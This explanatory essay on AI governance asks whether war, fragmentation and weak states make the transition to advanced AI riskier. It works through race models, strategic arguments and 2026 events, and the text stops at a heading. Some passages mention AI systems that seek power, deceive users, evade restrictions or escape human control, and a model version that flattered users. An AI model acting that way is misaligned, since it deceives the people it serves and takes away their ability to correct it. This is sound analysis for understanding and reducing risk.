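# Does a world in crisis make the transition to advanced AI more dangerous?

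## What the question asks

This question belongs to AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions can steer artificial intelligence. People who answer yes claim that war, weakened governments and broken alliances raise the chance that the arrival of advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including research on AI itself. The transition is the years in which developers build such systems, the systems spread, and people either bring them under lasting control or fail to. If AI does much of the research that leads to the next AI, the transition could take only a few years, and the state of the world during that time could matter a good deal.

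### Why the arrival of advanced AI could go wrong

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. They then test it to learn how it behaves. Tests miss things, and a system may behave differently in a situation nobody tried, which is an ordinary engineering problem when the system is weak.

Many researchers fear that a very capable AI system could do much more harm than a less capable one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the basic argument in four steps. First, some AI systems become capable enough to pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Second, some of these systems develop goals that conflict with human goals. Third, some of those with conflicting goals seek power, since power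 helps with almost any goal. Fourth, people permanently lose power. The argument depends on every step, so a reader who doubts any one of them should doubt the conclusion at least as much.

"AI catastrophe" here means a civilization-scale disaster, which AI could cause in several ways. People could lose control of an AI system, so that they can no longer correct or stop it when it acts against their intentions. Someone could misuse AI, for example to mount a biological or cyber attack. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit paired these two dangers. AI could also set off a war.

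Such a disaster need not be existential, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the two apart with an identity:

$$P(E) = p_{\text{cat}}\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}}) + P(E \text{ without the catastrophe})$$

E stands for an existential outcome, p_cat for the probability of the civilization-scale catastrophe, and Q_cat for the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once that catastrophe has happened. The formula's last term allows for a slow and permanent loss of human power without any single disaster. A crisis could do harm by making the catastrophe more likely, which raises p_cat, and by leaving the survivors less able to recover, which lowers Q_cat.

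Guarding against any of this takes time, because much of the work can start only when a system exists in some form. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities and for cases where it deceives users or gets around its restrictions, retrain it if they find any, and test again. Each round uses specialists and computing power that could have gone into the next model. "Corner-cutting" means skipping or shortening these rounds, which lets a developer finish sooner. Some safety work benefits the developer enough to justify the effort, since customers and generals both want systems that do what they are told. The worry is about the rest, where the developer bears the whole burden of caution, including the delay, while everyone else shares the benefit.

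### Crisis, fragmentation and state capacity

A crisis is a period when governments face acute threats and short deadlines, such as a war, a war scare, a pandemic or a financial collapse. Fragmentation is the weakening of the alliances, treaties and shared institutions that states use to coordinate. It includes growing doubt about security guarantees, which are strong states' promises to defend their allies. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Researchers measure it by factors such as tax collection, skilled staff and enforcement.

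The phrase "a world in crisis" conflates these. They often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. A state in mortal danger can be very strong, as Britain and the United States were in the Second World War, when they taxed, rationed and directed industry on a scale that neither had managed before. A country that has been at peace for generations may lack the inspectors to enforce its building code, let alone a rule about AI. Treaties can lapse even in quiet years. War can also strengthen an alliance, as it did when Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

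The distinction matters because one of the three may raise the danger from AI while another lowers it. A war, for example, might make AI developers hurry but also give governments the power to stop their work. Someone who measured only how bad world events were would then learn very little about the danger from AI.

### Ord's risk factors and Clare's mechanisms

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the claim its usual form in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines a risk factor as a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe without itself being the catastrophe. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls the opposite, a condition that lowers the probability, a security factor. Epidemiologists reason the same way about smoking when they ask how much less disease there would be without it, even if no death certificate lists it as a cause.

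Let X be the catastrophe and f the level of the factor. Write f_sq for the level at present (the status quo) and f_min for the lowest level it could take. The factor's contribution to the risk is then

$$\Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{sq}}) - \Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{min}})$$

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ord explains the idea by imagining a button that guarantees no war between great powers for a century (*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). He guesses that pressing it would remove about a tenth of the total existential risk. He estimates the total at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in 60.

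Both numbers are personal judgments. According to the review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a more skeptical treatment of such thin evidence could put the total risk at one in 1,000. That disagreement is about the level of risk, while the causal claim is about how a crisis changes it. Two people could be more than a hundredfold apart on the level and still agree that war raises it by a tenth, though they would disagree about how much anyone should do about it.

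The contributions this formula measures overlap, as Ord says in the interview, so they may not add up to the total. If war breaks alliances, removing war also removes some of the harm from fragmentation, and adding the two contributions counts that harm twice. The formula also compares only two levels of a factor, so it doesn't show how the effect changes between them. For example, some alarm might make governments careful before further alarm makes them reckless.

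Ord is also wary of scenarios that require two rare disasters at once. If two independent events each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is one in 10,000. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the claim about crises, because crises are common and the claim takes the arrival of advanced AI as given. But for the claim to hold, there must be some way for a crisis to increase the risk from AI.

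In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare asks the reader to imagine a "tension metre" for relations between the great powers. It would have stood at its maximum during the Second World War and quite low in the years after the Soviet Union fell. He argues that high tension does damage before any fighting starts.

Tension between countries speeds up the development of dangerous technology, and countries in a hurry may neglect safety. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on developing such weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Tension also undermines cooperation on unrelated issues. In 2022, China walked out of climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan, and the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts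 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. During the Cold War, tension made officials more inclined to see hostile intent in false alarms. Even a war that civilization easily survives can change the institutions and the balance of power under which people later govern a new technology.

These cases establish that the mechanisms are real, but not how often they operate or what effect tension has on balance. One of the cases is mixed evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in the middle of the Cold War, but their rivalry helped keep the Soviet biological weapons program going afterward.

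### Four channels and three counterclaims

Applied to AI, the claim runs through four channels:

1. Corner-cutting on safety. In a race, a contest in which each developer gains by finishing first and safety work costs time, a hated rival makes losing look worse and testing look like a luxury. Race models call this enmity: how much worse a developer finds a rival's safe victory than its own.
2. Failed coordination. States that would all be safer with common limits on AI cannot agree on them, or cannot trust one another to keep them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that cooperation between countries and laboratories may need a peaceful climate, and recommends using the peace while it lasts.
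3. Militarized development, in which armed forces direct, pay for or hurry AI work for use against an enemy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes in its account of the AI race the possibility that actors will risk everyone's extinction rather than accept their own defeat.
4. Governments unable to oversee the technology. Officials who are busy with an emergency, or short of money and experts, cannot inspect what developers are doing; Ord makes the general point that a big enough problem uses up the capacity to solve others.

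There are also three arguments that crises could make the transition safer. The first is that crises produce agreements, because shared fear gives leaders a reason to accept limits they had refused before. For this reason, some people hope for a warning shot from AI, a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. The second is that crises build stronger states, which keep the taxes, agencies and experts they acquired in the emergency. The third is that crises may slow AI down by destroying wealth, interrupting chip supplies or drawing engineers and electricity into other work, which could give safety researchers time to catch up.

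None of the counterclaims rules out any of the ways a crisis could make the transition more dangerous. For example, the same war could make developers reckless, delay them by three years and end in a treaty. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which effects are large and whether the helpful ones arrive before advanced AI does.

### Reverse causation and confounding

If AI developers tested their systems less in years of high tension, there would be at least three possible explanations. The most obvious is that the tension made them careless.

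One possibility is reverse causation, in which AI caused the tension. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI well short of human level can already act as a risk factor for other catastrophes. Their examples include a growing sense of an arms race between technological superpowers, which could inhibit coordination between states, discourage precautions and attract money to autonomous weapons. Believing there is a race is enough to cause these effects. 80,000 Hours describes a similar loop, in which states that expect an advantage from powerful AI race to develop it and worsen their relations. If causation ran only from AI to the crisis, a peace settlement would leave AI just as dangerous, but if it runs both ways, reducing either problem helps with the other.

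The other reading is confounding, in which a third cause produces both the crisis and the AI danger. A government that dislikes outside constraints of every kind might leave its alliances and also scrap its safety rules for AI. Fragmentation and corner-cutting would then rise together, but rebuilding the alliances would not bring back the rules. A sudden shift in the balance of power could also cause both, if it frightened the declining state into a confrontation and a rushed AI program.

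Ord's button avoids these difficulties because it is defined to remove war and change nothing else directly. In the historical record, peaceful periods differ from violent ones in many other ways, and a conditional probability estimated from that record reflects all of those differences. So the formula above answers the causal question only if "f = f_min" means that somebody lowered f, not that f happened to be low.

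Readers can also mistake a change in the estimated risk for a change in the risk itself, as Ord points out in a later update on the risks in his book. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk from climate change, whereas evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than scientists had feared lowered only their estimate of that risk. Similarly, a war could make observers more worried about AI by revealing how carelessly governments treat a dangerous technology, without making AI any more dangerous.

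### What each kind of evidence could show

No one has yet seen a complete transition to advanced AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models of a race work out what follows from stated assumptions. They can show that enmity reduces safety under some conditions and not others, which is a useful check on the intuition that it always does, but they cannot show that real laboratories meet those conditions. Strategic arguments about who would build AI, and how fast, can identify a consideration that reverses the expected effect, but they are much less useful for weighing considerations against each other.

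Historical cases show how governments acted under threat, including the technologies they built in a hurry, the treaties they signed after a fright, and the agencies they set up and kept. Historians can establish the order of events, which helps rule out reverse causation. But there are few cases, and writers tend to pick the memorable ones. Statistical studies cover many more wars, alliances and governments, and can adjust for some confounding factors. However, they can only measure outcomes that leave a record, such as tax revenue or whether a state broke a treaty, and researchers must then argue that findings about those outcomes also apply to AI.

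Experiments deal best with both problems of inference, because the researcher decides at random who faces the threat. But the threat is mild, and the participants are seldom people who run countries or AI companies. War games use participants closer to the real ones and let them choose under pressure, but they know it is a game. Forecasts collect what informed people expect, including numerical estimates. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that for unprecedented risks there is almost no feedback to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, and that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

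The events of 2026 come closest to direct observation, because they involve real AI developers, armies and deadlines. They can show whether a channel is operating now, but they cannot easily show what would have happened in calmer times, because there is no other version of the year to compare them with.

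## Formal models of a race under hostility

Researchers have modeled corner-cutting mathematically more often than the other three channels. They specify what each developer wants and what it can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices at which no developer would do better by changing only its own choice.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a capability $c$ (its talent, money and equipment) and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its safety level alone determines the probability of disaster, $1 - s$.

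A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

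Now take two teams that both know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can finish first only by dropping its own safety below $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is therefore worth at most $s - \Delta$ to the rival, since that is its chance of succeeding without a disaster. Staying behind is worth $(1 - e)s$, because the leader avoids disaster with probability $s$ and the rival values that outcome at $1 - e$. So the rival overtakes only if

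$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

This matches the result in the paper. Lower safety levels can also be stable, because if a rival has already cut its precautions further than the leader has, the leader has no room to add any. The formula therefore gives the safest of the possible equilibria.

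Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.4. The leader's safety is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. The rival could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below 0.45, but it would gain nothing, because staying behind already gives it an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If enmity rises to 1 while the lead and both sides' technology stay the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

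Enmity has no effect while it is smaller than the lead. A leader ahead by 0.8 stays completely safe while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Hostility is therefore dangerous in this model only when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than its rival's success. With two teams, enmity above 1 would not lower the leader's safety any further than an enmity of 1 does, because a rival that has already skipped every precaution cannot go any faster. A team that hostile might take other steps, such as starting a preventive war, but teams in this model can only adjust their safety.

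Enmity is also a ratio. Without fixing the values at 1 and 0, it is

$$e = \frac{\text{value of own success} - \text{value of rival's success}}{\text{value of own success} - \text{value of disaster}}$$

A war that makes the enemy's victory look worse raises enmity by increasing the numerator. An accident that makes an AI disaster look worse lowers enmity, because it increases the denominator, which is the gap between success and disaster. If that gap doubled, enmity of 0.8 would become 0.4, and with a lead of 0.3 the risk would fall from about 63% to 25%. A crisis could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether it increases fear of an enemy or fear of AI.

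### Prizes and impatience

A crisis may also make winning more valuable, at least to the people racing. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study this in *To regulate or not* using an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whatever has worked well for others instead of calculating the best choice. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them multiplies its speed by $v$, but a developer that always skips them loses everything with probability $p$.

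When the final prize is much larger than what developers earn along the way, universal safety is better for them only if the risk $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/v$, because everyone finishes $v$ times as fast if everyone skips precautions. But a lone unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behavior spreads only if $p > 1 - 1/(3v)$. With a speed gain of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between those values, unsafe behavior spreads even though all developers would do better if everyone took precautions.

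Careful developers usually prevail when the prize is far off and ordinary earnings matter more. A war could therefore do harm just by convincing leaders that the race will be short and the winner will take everything. Below the lower threshold, Han and colleagues rate universal carelessness as the better outcome, but they count only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster would kill bystanders, 33% would be far too high a risk to accept.

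Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the prize from impatience. Each of $N$ laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stood to gain. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

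$$Nr + \kappa (N - 1)\pi$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, a measure of impatience; $\pi$ is the contested prize as a share of everything at stake; and $\kappa$ is how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning that prize. Impatience is counted $N$ times because each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger but gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner. Under a common rule for all laboratories, the required reduction would be only $r$, because someone wins the prize at any speed.

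With three laboratories and Gan's main assumptions, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month when the laboratories race and 0.25% under the common rule. Racing laboratories take 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The result here depends mostly on the prize. Cutting $\pi$ from one half to one quarter lowers the racing risk to 49%, while doubling the discount rate would raise the hurdle only from about 8.3% to 9%. If these proportions are roughly right, a crisis does more harm by making leaders think that second place is worthless than by making them impatient.

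This also suggests a remedy, a windfall clause, in which each firm promises to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the Armstrong model. If firms pledge half the prize to causes, and regard the prize going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 52%. They also find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, which supports the counterclaim that crises produce agreements. But every firm has to believe that a winner with enormous new power will keep its promise, which is much harder to believe of an enemy.

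### Rivals: how many, and how visible

A crisis could increase or reduce the number of racers. Countries that no longer trust an ally's security guarantee might start their own AI programs, while a wartime government might merge its laboratories. In most cases, more racers mean more risk. Gan estimates the risk at 53% for two laboratories, 75% for three and 81% for four or five. In the Armstrong model, the average risk depends on how widely capabilities vary. With enmity at 1, every team's capability public, and capabilities varying over a range as wide as the safety scale, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

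These effects can cancel out. In the Armstrong model, a war that doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1 but merged five teams into two would leave the average risk unchanged at 67%.

The one exception is that extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and a capability range of 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five, so the exception applies where the risk is already low.

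More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, not even its own, because both choose complete safety. The average risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners that it wouldn't have if it were guessing. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, the risk can be higher if teams know only their own capability than if they know both, but complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

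On this view, the secrecy that comes with a crisis might help. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety researchers understand. The firms can hold back together, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, because each expects that breaking away would set off a race.

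That threat works only if each firm can see what the other builds. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a system and when its rival finds out. A cheating firm can use the delay to build a lasting lead, so at intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Slower progress in safety research also makes pacing harder. So does impatience, because the worst risks of a long race lie in the future.

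The two results conflict because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety once, with no chance to react. Teams can then learn that the race is close, but they can't use that knowledge to enforce restraint. Real developers can react, and they already have a fair idea of their own strength, so they lack the ignorance that keeps the race peaceful in the older model. If there is any restraint to protect, a crisis that ends inspections and visits probably makes things worse.

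### When a greater danger ends the race

In some models, a severe enough shared danger makes everyone slow down, as one might expect, while in others the size of the danger makes no difference.

Fudenberg and Koh find a range of outcomes. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and $g$ the speed of safety research, with 1 as the fastest possible speed of AI development. What matters is how a summary measure of disaster risk, the effective hazard, compares with two cutoffs:

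$$(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1 - g)\,\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the extra profit from speed outweighs the danger, and lasting restraint is impossible. Above 1, a race with no letup is impossible, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain from a brief period of safety. Between the cutoffs, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, depending on which the firms expect, although both firms would prefer restraint. In this range, a breakdown of trust could start a race without any change in the technology, the profits or the danger.

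In this model, the closest parameter to enmity is $\beta$, the harm that a rival's progress does. If the hazard is constant and everything else stays the same, a larger $\beta$ lowers the first cutoff and does not change the second, so pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger. A race is worth less when a rival's progress does more harm, so the threat of a race is a stronger deterrent. Enmity never reduces the risk in the Armstrong model, where teams cannot threaten each other.

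Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no amount of shared danger will stop a race. Two states are deciding whether to deploy advanced AI. The system is worth $V$ to the state that deploys first and costs $I$ to deploy. With probability $p$ it is safe, and otherwise both states suffer ruin, at a cost of $D$ each. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

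$$\text{Leader: } pV - (1 - p)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower: } -(1 - p)D$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $D$. A state prefers leading to following whenever $V > I/p$, however bad ruin would be.

Suppose deployment lowers a state's payoff by 10, ruin lowers it by 1,000, and the chance of safety is 0.8. Deploying a system worth 100 then has an expected payoff of 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, so a state with no rival would not deploy it. But a state that expects its rival to deploy the same system would get −200 by waiting, so it deploys too. Deployment makes sense without a rival only if the system is worth more than 262.5, but a rival lowers that threshold to 12.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region. If ruin lowered the payoff by 2,000 instead, the upper figure would rise to 512.5 and the lower one would not change, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.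 Tan concludes that even a warning shot would not slow the race.

Distrust makes this worse, and people at war rarely think well of the enemy's safety standards. If a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it also sees going first as a way to reduce the danger. Tan calls this added incentive a saviour premium, and in this example it is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The premium grows with the severity of ruin, so the leaders who fear AI most could be the most eager to deploy it first.

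*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing means developing with maximum safety, and a state that pauses can still win but is less likely to. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, and a catastrophe does harm $C$.

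Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything ($W = 1$) and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of catastrophe. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82% but creates a 12% risk of catastrophe. Under their formulas, a joint pause is stable once $C$ exceeds about 1.6, meaning that catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Against a rival that is already racing, pausing only reduces the risk from 15% to 12%, so it makes sense only if $C$ exceeds about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause, as it does between Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs.

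The winner's advantage $W$ covers hostility as well as military and economic gains. If $W$ falls to 0.7, a joint pause is stable when states put the cost of catastrophe at about 0.8 or more. Two states that put it at 1.2 could therefore keep a pause in calmer times, but a crisis that raised $W$ to 1 would break it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government thinks catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

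Tan and the others disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens if a developer holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway, so waiting doesn't reduce the danger, and the danger shouldn't affect anyone's choice. Tan notes that nuclear deterrence is different because a state that waits survives, so the worse a war would be, the more reluctant it is to strike. In Roussel and colleagues' model, keeping a joint pause removes a 12% risk, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that slows down can get its rival to slow down too.

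The laboratories in Gan's model are in between, since each controls its own part of the danger. If one of the three adopts the slow pace of the common rule while the others respond as they like, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan also doubts that safety requirements are enough without a limit on speed, an objection that applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the laboratories would offset some of the added safety by going faster.

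A crisis can change which model applies, as well as the numbers in it. Two governments with working inspections and a record of kept promises have some reason to expect each other to reciprocate restraint. If a crisis destroys both, each may reasonably assume that the other will press on, and then Tan's arithmetic holds. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rival was far behind, but expects a sprint near the end unless the two sides also share the prize.

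### Numbers that nobody has measured

None of these models can show how much a real crisis adds to the risk. Nobody knows whether the enmity between the United States and China is 0.4 or 0.9, or how much a year of war would change it. With a lead of 0.3, an increase in enmity from 0.4 to 0.45 would raise the risk from 25% to 33%, and an increase to 0.9 would raise it to 67%. The lead is just as hard to measure. Han and colleagues say they used a model because data on the race were not available.

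Gan states that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Several, including the 75% risk at full speed, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that risk were 25%, a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who also have no experience of superintelligence.

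The models are more useful for showing whether a factor raises or lowers the danger, and some of these results hold up well. In nearly all of the models, a larger prize for the winner makes the race more dangerous, and extra racers usually do too. Enmity can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether rivals can respond to each other's moves. Knowledge can also do either, depending on whether there is any restraint to enforce. None of these models includes a war or an alliance, so the reader has to judge how a war or a broken alliance would affect any of these factors.

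There is a little evidence on whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a version of Han's race. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step. An unsafe move advanced it by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%.

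Instead, the players responded to each other. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main prediction had failed, so a new experiment should test them. The patterns fit the idea that the closeness of a race matters more than the size of the danger. However, each setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike in experiments where a whole group loses if it misses a target. The researchers also did not vary how much the players disliked each other.

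## Arguments about war, speed and who builds AI

The race models leave out attacks on data centers, government takeovers of laboratories, and chip shortages. Writers on strategy discuss these possibilities in prose. Their arguments are harder to check than equations, but they cover more of what a war would change.

### War as an accelerator

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China carries three dangers: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI they build. They expect a race to make loss of control more likely by encouraging corner-cutting and making joint safety research harder.

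Uncertainty is one way a race could cause war. Officials can use satellites to count missiles and bombers but not to measure AI capability, so both sides may believe they would win. Automated weapons also leave less time to think in a crisis. A state that was losing ground might even automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

That argument is mostly about how the race could lead to war. For war to speed up the race, leaders have to become willing to accept more danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how they might. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as human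 extinction. Going ahead then looks like the smaller risk.

A less hostile government could reach the opposite conclusion from the same technical facts. If it regards a Chinese victory as 40% as bad as extinction, and gives the Chinese system the same 10% chance of escaping control, then waiting is as bad as a 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 9.2% chance of extinction, slightly better than the 10% from going ahead. Enmity therefore helps determine whether the government builds a system at all, as well as how carefully a team builds one, which was its effect in the race models.

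Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing toward superintelligence. They see less secrecy and technology control than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. If they are right, a crisis could add more danger, because it could frighten two ordinary competitors into a real race. Two countries already racing at full speed could not go much faster because of a war.

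Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI companies cut corners even without a war. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releasing a model for many months.

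Brundage concedes that better procedures explain part of this change. But he argues that they should also have caught more faults before release, and OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. This isn't conclusive, because a product with more users will have more of its faults exposed. If he is right, ordinary commercial rivalry is enough to make companies cut corners, and a war would add to an existing problem. It could also spread the problem to armed forces, which he expects to abandon their slow, cautious purchasing once delay looks too risky.

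### War as a brake

War also destroys things that AI developers need. On March 1, 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline, and Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

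The war affected the region's long-term plans less. In June, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quoted experts who said major companies would not abandon the Gulf. In early September, state-backed companies were still building a 5-gigawatt AI complex in Abu Dhabi, according to *Gulf Data Center Projects Go Ahead Despite the Risks of War* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026). The Saudi company Humain said its plans for more than 6 gigawatts were on schedule.

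Days later, Reuters reported that the Emirates were redesigning the Abu Dhabi project because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The new plan replaces a single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). Hardened sites usually cost more and take longer to build, so the war may have slowed the project without ending it.

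This was also a mild test. The leading AI companies do most of their work in the United States, so an outage at a bank in Dubai doesn't delay their next models.

A war over Taiwan would disrupt AI development much more, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even then, developers would keep the chips they already had. If their computing power had been doubling every year, two years without deliveries would leave them with as much as when the war began, a quarter of what they would otherwise have had. Better algorithms would continue to raise performance, although researchers need chips to test new ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), estimated that algorithms probably account for at least half of AI progress.

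The losses would also be uneven. American companies such as Nvidia rely on Taiwanese factories, while China has been building its own chip industry under American export controls. Losing Taiwan's output could therefore slow everyone down and shrink the American lead. In the race models, hostility is most dangerous when the race is close, so the risk could rise even if the race slowed.

More expensive energy or credit would mostly hold back the construction of new data centers, while existing ones would keep running. A government that regards AI as a weapon will also probably find the electricity and money for it during a war, at the expense of other users.

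### When delay helps

A delay is useful only if safety research slows down less than AI development does. Suppose that advanced AI is four years away, and that learning to control it would take six years of research at the present pace. Researchers would then have done two-thirds of the work when the system arrived. Now suppose that a war halves the speed of AI development, so that the system takes eight years:

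- If safety research slows by a quarter, researchers finish all six years' worth of work in time.
- If it also slows by half, they finish four years' worth, and the delay has gained nothing.
- If it slows by three-quarters, they finish only two years' worth, and the delay has made things worse.

If a war multiplies the speed of AI development by $a$ and the speed of safety research by $b$, it multiplies the amount of safety work finished before advanced AI arrives by $b/a$, whether the war slows AI development or speeds it up. For example, if AI development doubles in speed and safety research speeds up by only 50%, researchers finish three-quarters as much safety work as they would have in peacetime.

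The two speeds are connected. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but describes this connection as an argument for it. The argument is that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and that they also hope to use powerful systems to do research. If all safety work depended on the newest models, $b$ would equal $a$ and no delay would help.

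That is probably too strong, because researchers can still learn a lot from existing models, and governments can write standards and train inspectors without any new ones. But if chips are scarce and a laboratory's leaders think an enemy is close behind, they are likely to give the chips to the next model rather than to safety research, which then slows down more than development does. A shortage that hit both sides in peacetime, with no enemy to fear, would be a better way to slow AI development than a war.

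### One national project

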